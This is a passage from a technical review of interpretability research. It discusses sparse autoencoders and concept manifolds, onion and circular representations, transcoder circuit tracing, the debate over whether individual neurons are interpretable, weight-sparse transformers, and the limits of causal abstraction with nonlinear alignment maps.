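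In all these tests, however, each activation belonged to only one of the concepts. Language models have to represent many concepts at once, and SpaDE has done badly on them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that it accounted for only about 62% of the variation in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with around 85% for most other SAEs. A proof in their appendix suggests why. If an activation is the sum of a part for Monday and a part for red, the nearest prototype will stand for "Monday and red", and no prototype will stand for Monday alone. Covering every combination of seven days and ten colours would take 70 prototypes, whereas an ordinary dictionary could use 17 directions. So although SpaDE avoids two assumptions, it works best under a third, that each activation contains only one concept.

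### Onions and circles

One reason to let an encoder respond to size comes from Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks to repeat up to nine random symbols. These networks read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running vector. The smallest networks, with vectors of 48 or 64 numbers, gave each symbol the same direction wherever it occurred and marked its position by the size of its contribution to the vector.

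In a simplified version, the network stores the sequence C A B as 1 × C + 0.1 × A + 0.01 × B. C is by far the largest part, so the network outputs C and removes it, which leaves A as the largest, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time. No direction corresponds to "A in second place". If the sequence were C A C, the total strength of C would be 1.01, which combines its first and third positions.

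To check this account, the researchers edited the stored vector so that the network would repeat the sequence with one symbol changed. In networks whose vector had 64 numbers, edits that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position never worked, and edits that assumed one for each pair of neighbouring symbols worked 1% of the time. Edits that assumed an onion representation worked 87% of the time. In networks whose vector had 1,024 numbers, the linear edits always worked, so these networks had a subspace for each position. But the onion edits worked 94% of the time there too, so a successful edit doesn't establish which representation a network uses.

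Onion representations are a counterexample to the strong claim that every feature is a direction, but so far a narrow one. They suit only tasks that recall items in order or in reverse. Csordás and colleagues did not look for them in transformers, but they suspect that large language models might use something similar, since those models also have to fit many features into a fairly small vector.

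*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports circles in transformers. The researchers grouped similar SAE directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the plot for one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and plots for other groups showed the same pattern for months and for the years of the twentieth century. The researchers also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

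A circle might still be a combination of simpler features. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that never occur together, as dog breeds might be. Real features meet this definition only to a degree. When 1,000 groups in GPT-2 were ranked by how well they met it, the circles for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th.

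They also tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions right on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set everything else in it to the average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so a model can contain a shape without being able to do the calculation that the shape seems suited to.

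As Engels and colleagues point out, a circular representation is still linear in the sense that it lies in a plane and a linear probe can read both of its coordinates. But it violates the narrower assumption behind most uses of SAEs, that each concept has one direction.

### Seven directions for seven days

Suppose the seven days lie at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary has seven directions, each pointing at one day. Wednesday's activation is 1 × the Wednesday direction. A ReLU encoder can pick it out by projecting the activation onto each direction, subtracting 0.62 (the projection of a neighbouring day) and rescaling the result. The reconstruction error is zero, and only one feature is active. Fewer directions could cover the same plane, but most days would need two active features, which would increase the sparsity penalty. For this reason, Engels and colleagues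 expect an SAE to learn many directions for one circle.

This description is perfect by every usual score, but the feature strengths don't record the order of the days. Wednesday's strengths are (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and Thursday's are (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Any two such lists differ by the same amount, so Thursday is no closer to Wednesday than Saturday is, and shuffling the features would not change the loss. Traces of the order remain only in the decoder, where the Wednesday and Thursday directions are 51 degrees apart and the Wednesday and Saturday directions are 154 degrees apart. Someone who looked at the features one by one would find seven excellent day detectors but would not see that the days form a cycle. Even the angles don't show that Thursday comes after Wednesday, since they would be the same if the week ran backwards.

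The dictionary also reconstructs points between the days inaccurately. Halfway from Wednesday to Thursday, the encoder activates both features at a strength of 0.74, and the reconstruction lands a third of a radius outside the circle. This error matters only if the network uses points between the days. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that Mistral 7B does. It placed "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

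Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, doubt that positions between days on the circle mean anything. In Llama-3.1-8B, stating a time of day moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. When they pushed the activation halfway to the next day, the model's predicted departure time for a train changed by about a minute. An equally large push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

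The researchers looked for other uses of the gaps and found none. Sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", mostly moved the activation towards the centre of the circle along one day's radius. In thousands of web page excerpts, the days formed seven separate clusters after the researchers subtracted the shift caused by the preceding words.

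Seven detectors may therefore describe how the network represents weekdays more accurately than a continuous ring does, although they don't show the order of the days. Weekdays are also the sort of concept most likely to fit this description, because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues studied continuous concepts. They used *manifold* to mean a curved, low-dimensional shape on which a concept's activations lie. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for temperatures and ages lay along lines, and those for colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface with the hues arranged in a circle. They steered the model by moving its activation in small steps from one typical value to the next. As they moved it from cold to hot, for example, the probabilities of words such as "freezing",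 "chilly", "warm" and "burning" changed smoothly.

Smooth steering is weaker evidence than it seems, because the result can depend on the layer. Gupta and colleagues found that steering weekdays near the model's output gave smooth changes, while steering them in an early layer gave sudden steps from one day to the next. Bhalla and colleagues steered colours and temperatures at layer 19 of 32, and nobody has reported whether steering them at an earlier layer would also give sudden steps.

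An SAE can represent a manifold in several ways:

- **Capture** means that a small, fixed group of directions spans the space around the manifold. The same features are active everywhere on it, and their strengths give the position.
- **Tiling** means that different features cover different stretches. In its cleanest form, shattering, hardly any two are active together, as in the seven-day dictionary.
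- **Dilution** is a messier kind of tiling, in which many redundant features overlap and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

Bhalla and colleagues prove when capture is possible. Suppose a manifold lies in a flat k-dimensional space and exactly k of the dictionary's directions span that space. If the SAE's reconstruction error is small and the cosine between any two directions in the dictionary is less than 1/(2k − 1) in magnitude, those k directions can reconstruct the manifold about as accurately. For a circle, where k is 2, every pair of directions must be within about 20 degrees of a right angle. The seven day directions fail this condition because neighbours are only 51 degrees apart. The theorem also assumes an ideal encoder that searches the dictionary afresh for each activation, and the single-layer encoder of a real SAE may not match it.

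One benchmark tests trained SAEs on 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds. The SAEs were TopK SAEs with 512 directions, trained with k (the number of active features) between 3 and 25. They captured the manifolds best when k was around 4, the number of manifolds in each data point. With fewer active features, unrelated manifolds shared the same directions, and with many more, each manifold was diluted across many directions. Nobody knows how many manifolds are active at once in a language model, so the best k for one is hard to guess.

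All five kinds of SAE trained on Llama-3.1-8B showed dilution. Adding features kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold well past the number of dimensions it needed. Among the features for calendar years, some followed the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others followed the decade. Each feature makes some sense alone, but someone would have to combine many of them to see a timeline.

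### Finding the shape afterwards

Bhalla and colleagues argue that if an SAE reconstructs activations well, its features must together preserve the shape of those activations. In their view, the mismatch between single-direction features and concepts that are not single directions isn't by itself a reason to reject the SAE. The important question is whether people can find the shape among the features.

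They look for it with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It treats each feature i as a switch sᵢ that is either on (+1) or off (−1), and gives each combination of switches a probability proportional to

exp(sum over pairs of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + sum of hᵢsᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is on. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly features i and j go together, or exclude each other, controlling for all the other features. Couplings are positive between features that capture a manifold, because they are active together, and strongly negative between features that shatter it, since Wednesday's feature is off whenever Thursday's is on. Grouping features by strong couplings of either sign should therefore recover the set in both cases.

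The method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias without any concepts specified in advance. It also found a group that nobody had described before, for uncertainty and measurement error in scientific writing. In a small comparison with three features for each of three concepts, the method separated the concepts clearly, while the angles between directions did not. This is a problem for searches that group directions by angle, such as the one by Engels and colleagues. But Bhalla and colleagues call their method a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

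Bhalla and colleagues' defence of SAEs supports Olah's objection to the critics' first premise, and they add that researchers can sometimes recover a curve from its separate features. Their results also help answer the common complaint that SAEs trained in different ways learn different features. Individual features matched poorly from one SAE to another, but the SAEs gave largely consistent positions along a given manifold. However, the defence covers only what an SAE reconstructs, and most of their SAEs missed around 15% of the variation. Good reconstruction also does not show that the network uses the features, and SAEs can find features that look meaningful even in networks with random weights.

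### What replacement models leave unexplained

Reconstruction errors become more serious when researchers join features into a circuit. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built such circuits using cross-layer transcoders. They trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

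Replacing every MLP in the small model with the transcoder's reconstruction left the most likely next token unchanged in 50% of cases. The test excluded the easiest cases by leaving out prompts where the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident, but the figure is still low for something meant to stand in for the model.

To study a particular prompt, they therefore repaired the replacement by adding back the difference between each MLP's real output and its reconstruction, and by holding the attention patterns at their real values. The repaired version gives exactly the same output as the original, but it would do so however bad the features were. They then drew an attribution graph, in which arrows show how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The differences they added back appear as nodes with arrows going out and none coming in.

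For one prompt that the researchers present as representative, features supplied 80% of the input to the important nodes and errors supplied the rest. Errors add up along a path, so only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt. That share was 37% with a separate transcoder for each layer. A full graph is also too big to read, so the researchers usually cut about 90% of the nodes, which loses about another 20% of the behaviour explained.

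Errors are more common on some prompts than on others. Haiku refused when someone used scrambled spelling and capitals to ask for password-stealing software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal. Anyone using such graphs for safety would want them to work on unusual inputs like this one.

Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to features in the repaired version and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they became less similar over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but did slightly worse on this test, so lower reconstruction error didn't bring a more faithful account of how the features interact.

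Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, its graphs also miss steps that depend on attention. When asked in what year the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which depended on attention. The team tried the method on many Haiku prompts and got satisfying insight into about a quarter of them. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe later replications and extensions by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

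More recently, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) used both features and manifolds to describe how Haiku places line breaks in text of a fixed width. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position along a curve. Each feature in a family is active over one part of the curve, much as each place cell in an animal's brain is active in one part of the space the animal moves through. Attention heads then twist the curve as part of the calculation, and a list of separate features would describe this step poorly.

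This kind of tiling doesn't appear for every ordered quantity. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) tested bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in three smaller models. When a model could compute the quantity from the token itself, the representations formed one-dimensional curves with tiling features. When it had to combine information from several positions or extract it from meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

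## Whether individual neurons are already simple units

Researchers train SAEs and transcoders because they doubt that a network's neurons can be understood individually. If neurons can be understood this way, a description could use them directly, without a second network or reconstruction error. Most researchers in the field gave up on that idea in the early 2020s. In October 2026, one of the people who had helped persuade them argued that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence.

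### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The neurons in an MLP are an obvious place to look for simple parts, because the layer's nonlinear function treats each of them separately. If two neurons have the values 1 and −1, a ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. Rotating the original pair by 45 degrees, applying the ReLU and rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead, so it matters which axes the network uses. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such function, although *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports some preference for particular axes there too. The same paper warns that a privileged axis need not stand for a single concept.

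Many individual neurons did not seem to be simple units. In a well-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Anthropic (2022) had already reported that neurons with a single clear meaning seemed rare in large language models.

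Superposition offered an explanation for why unrelated features share a neuron, which is that they rarely occur together. If so, the choice of which features share a neuron is close to arbitrary, and studying the neuron reveals little. Researchers therefore turned to learned features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, for example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer.

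Superposition is only one explanation for polysemantic neurons, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Two features could lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### The case that the evidence was misread

Cammarata describes his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis. He worked on the original InceptionV1 studies at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire. He now thinks the neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review.

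Cammarata also withdraws his interpretation of the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they thought the network was storing the feature there for later layers to recover. He now says that nothing in the network reads that combination of neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit of the same form.

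Cammarata's main new evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, he and his colleagues could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. He kept the model's size and training data the same but added newer techniques that help deep layers learn, and now finds 99–100% of those neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts. For example, a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. Under superposition, one would instead expect the smaller versions to have more neurons that respond to mixtures of unrelated things.

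This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't by itself force a network to combine unrelated things. It is weaker evidence about the original InceptionV1, whose design still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it. To explain those layers, he relies on watching neurons develop. The least legible neurons he could find expanded step by step to detect related things, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. In a language model, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

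This account is hard to test by looking at a finished neuron, because a person can usually think of a chain of small steps connecting any two things it responds to. Records of training are a better test, because they show whether each new response began close to an existing one.

### Auditing a language model

Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, and it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. The audits count each sign separately, as one *pole*. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job (often with small related offshoots), about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A neuron with a different job at each pole would count as two poles with one job each, so the share of neurons with only one job could be well below 90%.

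Earlier audits gave far lower figures. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in the model studied by Bricken and colleagues scored 0 out of 14 on their scale, and a project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better models and tools may explain some of the difference, but the standard has also changed.

The number of functions a neuron seems to have depends on how weak an activation the auditor counts. One of the neurons responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. Auditors can also set the cutoff either as a share of tokens or as an activation level. Suppose a neuron's highest activation is 10 and it rises above 5 on one token in a thousand. An auditor who examines the top 1% of tokens will look at ten tokens per thousand, nine of them at or below half strength,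 and will probably list more functions than an auditor who looks only at activations above 5.

Whether a neuron has one job also depends on what counts as one. Two closely related idioms in different languages could be one job or two. Tools can also miss a connection between activations. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's activations seemed unrelated but occurred where the next word was "boat", and a tool that looked only at earlier words could not detect this. Cammarata puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures nearer 97% in the sets he has examined more closely, counting strong activations, but these samples are small. He included an overall figure because early readers wanted one, but he thinks the reasons things share a neuron matter more.

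### Testing sparsity and descriptions

In November, Cammarata and his colleagues published a more formal study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of the chosen experts' activations on each pass and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the real text, rose by only 2.9%.

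Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They treat whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike as a separate, secondary question, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents also wrote a short description of what each neuron does, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

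- Given only the description, a judge model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- The judge predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions into the model repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
- Text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

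The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because random text is an easy comparison. A description that captured only the general topic might do well against random text and still fail to distinguish one American state from another. The 73% is better evidence because it depends on when and how strongly the neuron fires. Both figures mainly concern strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues find that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

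The sparsity result looks different across more models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons per token each of 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary, or dense, models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

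The figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also depends on whether one counts the shared expert, which processes every token alongside the experts that the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched, and inneratom-ai calculates that their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons if one includes it. The router may also make neurons look cleaner. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons responded to few distinct tokens partly because the router had already sorted the tokens, though inneratom-ai hasn't checked this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

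An average over ordinary text can also hide failures on unusual text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) wants the neuron descriptions tested on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. These inputs are closer than ordinary text to the cases that safety researchers worry about, and to the scrambled request that produced mostly error nodes in the transcoder graphs.

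### Reading what a neuron adds

Most audits examine what makes a neuron fire, but in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine what it contributes. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so one can try to interpret the vector directly. Their example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have little in common, and an automated description of them doesn't mention John.

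In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Experiments that moved neurons' outputs to other layers showed that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure isn't directly comparable with Cammarata's audit. A neuron can fire on unrelated inputs and still pass this test, as the John neuron does, so knowing what a neuron adds isn't enough to predict when it will add it. The figure also depends on the J-lens, which translates an internal vector into words by estimating how small changes to the vector would affect the model's later output. The J-lens averages these effects over many positions in text, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, say that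 some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. The J-lens is also a linear map, so it makes one of the assumptions in dispute.

Other studies give less support to the idea that individual neurons are simple units. *Darkness Visible* (2026) named the functions of 27 neurons in GPT-2 but classed about 3,040 others as entangled, because the knowledge they hold is spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap also find facts spread across neurons but count them as readable. In AlexNet, an image classifier older than InceptionV1, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found explanations based on neurons less complete and harder to understand than ones based on principal components. Cammarata's view that newer designs are cleaner could fit both results, but someone would have to test it on those networks.

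Even if individual neurons are simple units, other parts of the network could still use superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the MLPs. The residual stream needs compression much more. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 459,000 neurons in 32 layers all write to a stream of 4,096 numbers. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. If this is right, SAEs may still be useful for the residual stream even if nobody needs them for neurons.

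### Circuits made of neurons

A neuron can be readable without being a good unit for explaining behaviour, so Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with SAE features as parts of circuits. They gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of incomplete sentences, such as "The parents" and "The parent", which it had to continue with "are" or "is". They ranked neurons by the difference in each neuron's activation between the two sentences, multiplied by the neuron's estimated effect on the choice of verb. Then they kept the top-ranked neurons and set the rest to their average values.

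About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the model's preference almost perfectly, and averaging out only those 200 removed nearly all of it. Circuits of the same size built from SAE features did no better. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because researchers measured the MLP's output, after the layer has mixed its neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect removed the rest of the SAEs' advantage.

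Neurons have a practical advantage because a circuit made of them has no error nodes. But Arora and colleagues replaced only MLP neurons in this test and left the attention layers as they were. A small circuit may also still be hard to interpret. In a harder task, going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, the units that made sense were small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as finding the state. Arora and colleagues could change the model's answer by altering these sets.

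### What critics say readable neurons leave out

Critics of Cammarata's essay mostly question how much it would help if he were right. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* gives three responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and thinks the hard problems remain as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues had already described their team's turn from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific safety problems.

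Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. The November studies partly address Potts's point, since they quantify what had been an impression. They address Hilton's much less, because most of a computation lies in how neurons combine.

Suppose one neuron outputs 1 when at least one of two statements is true, and another outputs 1 when both are. Both neurons are easy to interpret. If the next layer subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's, the network computes XOR. If it uses only the first, the network computes OR, and if it uses only the second, the network computes AND. The two neurons have the same descriptions in all three networks, so telling the networks apart also requires reading the connections, and a large model has far more connections than neurons.

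Readable neurons can be useful even without an understanding of the whole network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons in open models detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered a model about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given further training.

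### Training a network with few connections

Another way to deal with the connections is to train a network that has very few. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers this way on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every table to zero, keeping fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few input and output connections.

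They gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task with the rest of the model held at its average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance.

One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit has nine connections. Its neurons and attention channels have 41 connections to the whole network, few enough for someone to check what else these parts do.

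A second circuit decides how many brackets are needed to close a list. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that this would fail on long lists, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The full model did fail on longer lists. This is stronger evidence for the description than a good score on familiar inputs, because they used it to predict a mistake that nobody had yet seen.

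These are favourable cases, since Gao and colleagues chose the three tasks they studied by hand because their circuits looked simple. Each task took a researcher about a day. Some parts of the circuits still had more than one meaning on the wider training data. Sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights was more capable and easier to interpret, but the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

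It therefore matters whether the findings carry over to ordinary models. One finding did, since dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, though possibly for a different reason. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two at each layer. They trained the sparse model so that a computation could switch from one model to the other partway through and still give nearly the dense model's answer. The results are preliminary. Each bridge is in effect an SAE whose features are the sparse model's activations, so this approach brings back the reconstruction error that working with neurons was supposed to avoid.

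## What happens when the linearity assumption is dropped

Researchers using sparse autoencoders or neuron audits start with candidate parts and try to work out what each one does. They can also work in the opposite direction, by writing down an algorithm that the network might be running and searching the activations for its intermediate steps. The steps needn't be neurons or directions, because the function that translates activations into steps can take any form. This freedom could help the search find onions, curves and other structures that linear methods miss, but if the function is flexible enough, the search also succeeds in networks that have learned nothing.

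### Swapping one step of an algorithm

An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if changing the algorithm's intermediate values always affects the output in the same way as making the matching changes inside the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, tested for this relation on a puzzle called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, a, b, c and d, and the answer is true if "a = b" and "c = d" are both true or both false. The obvious algorithm compares a with b, compares c with d, and checks whether the two results agree.

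The basic test is an *interchange intervention*. It takes a base input and a source input, and replaces one intermediate value for the base with the corresponding value for the source. Swapping the result for the left pair works like this in the algorithm:

| Input | a = b? | c = d? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: cat, cat, dog, pig | true | false | false |
| Source: hen, fox, cow, cow | false | true | false |
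| Base, with the source's left-pair result | false | false | true |

To make the matching swap in the network, researchers run it on the source and record the part of the activation that supposedly holds the left-pair result. They then run it on the base, replace that part with the recorded values, and let the later layers run. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, the output should change from false to true. The source's answer is also false, so copying it wouldn't produce this change. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Guessing would score about 50% on this task.

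To run the test, researchers need to know which part of the activation to overwrite. They find it with an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns an activation into a new list of numbers. Some entries in the list represent the left-pair result, others represent the right-pair result, and the rest correspond to nothing in the algorithm. Researchers swap entries in this list, then run the map backwards to get an activation the network can use.

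The simplest map leaves the activation unchanged and assigns each variable its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues show how this can fail with a network of two neurons that computes "p and q", where p and q are 0 or 1:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs true when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose the base is p = 0, q = 1 and the source is p = 1, q = 1. Swapping p should make the output true. But copying h₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs false, because each neuron mixes p and q. Rotating the pair of neurons by 20 degrees separates p and q, and swapping p after the rotation gives 1.88, which is above the threshold.

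*Distributed alignment search* finds such rotations automatically. It leaves the network and the algorithm fixed and adjusts only the rotation, using gradient descent to make swaps in the network give the outputs that the algorithm predicts. On hierarchical equality, swaps in the first layer of a small network gave the predicted output 100% of the time, compared with 73% for the best match using whole neurons. The method did not find a good match for every algorithm. When Geiger and colleagues tested one that stores the first object and does everything else at the end, the score never rose far above 50%.

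Another of their results was less clear. They trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, for example with "car" in place of "taxi". The search found a part of the activation that perfectly matched a variable recording whether the first word implies the second. But this part split almost perfectly into two smaller parts, one for each word. Swapping both words has the same effect as swapping the relation between them, so the model may have stored only the two words there and compared them later.

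A rotation assumes linearity, because each variable has to occupy a flat subspace. Researchers also had to choose the number of dimensions in advance until *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version of the method that learns it. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and Geiger and colleagues noted that their swaps would also make sense with nonlinear maps.

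### Why an unrestricted map matches any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens when the alignment map can be any reversible function applied layer by layer. Given any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five conditions, some map makes every interchange intervention come out right. The conditions are:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
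- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The last condition means the network and the algorithm give the same answers on ordinary inputs. So "any algorithm" means any way of arriving at those answers, including ways unrelated to how the network works. The other conditions are fairly mild. For transformers with random starting weights, Sutter and colleagues prove that different inputs almost surely give different activations, provided the arithmetic is exact. The condition on outputs can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but seems to hold in practice.

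The proof works because each input produces a different activation, so the activation identifies the input. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore take the activation for (cat, cat, dog, pig) and set the entry for the left-pair result to "true", since the left pair is equal. The spare entries can hold the information that identifies the input.

After the swap, the list contains "false" for the left pair alongside the fingerprint of (cat, cat, dog, pig). No input produces this combination, so nothing yet determines which activation the map should return for it when run backwards. The map can therefore return one that makes the later layers output "true", as the algorithm requires. It can do this for every possible swap without using the same activation twice, because infinitely many activations lead to each output. The map compares the left pair, so the network never has to do so and only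 needs to turn the activation it receives into an answer.

Méloux and colleagues had already found several algorithms in a single XOR network. The theorem shows that the same is true of practically every network if there are no limits on the map. But it proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues describe this map as an extreme form of overfitting, since it relies on perfect information about both the network and its inputs.

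### What learned maps can do

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn flexible maps in practice. They used reversible neural networks, which they could make more powerful by adding layers or widening them. For hierarchical equality, their main version had ten layers, while the network they were explaining had three.

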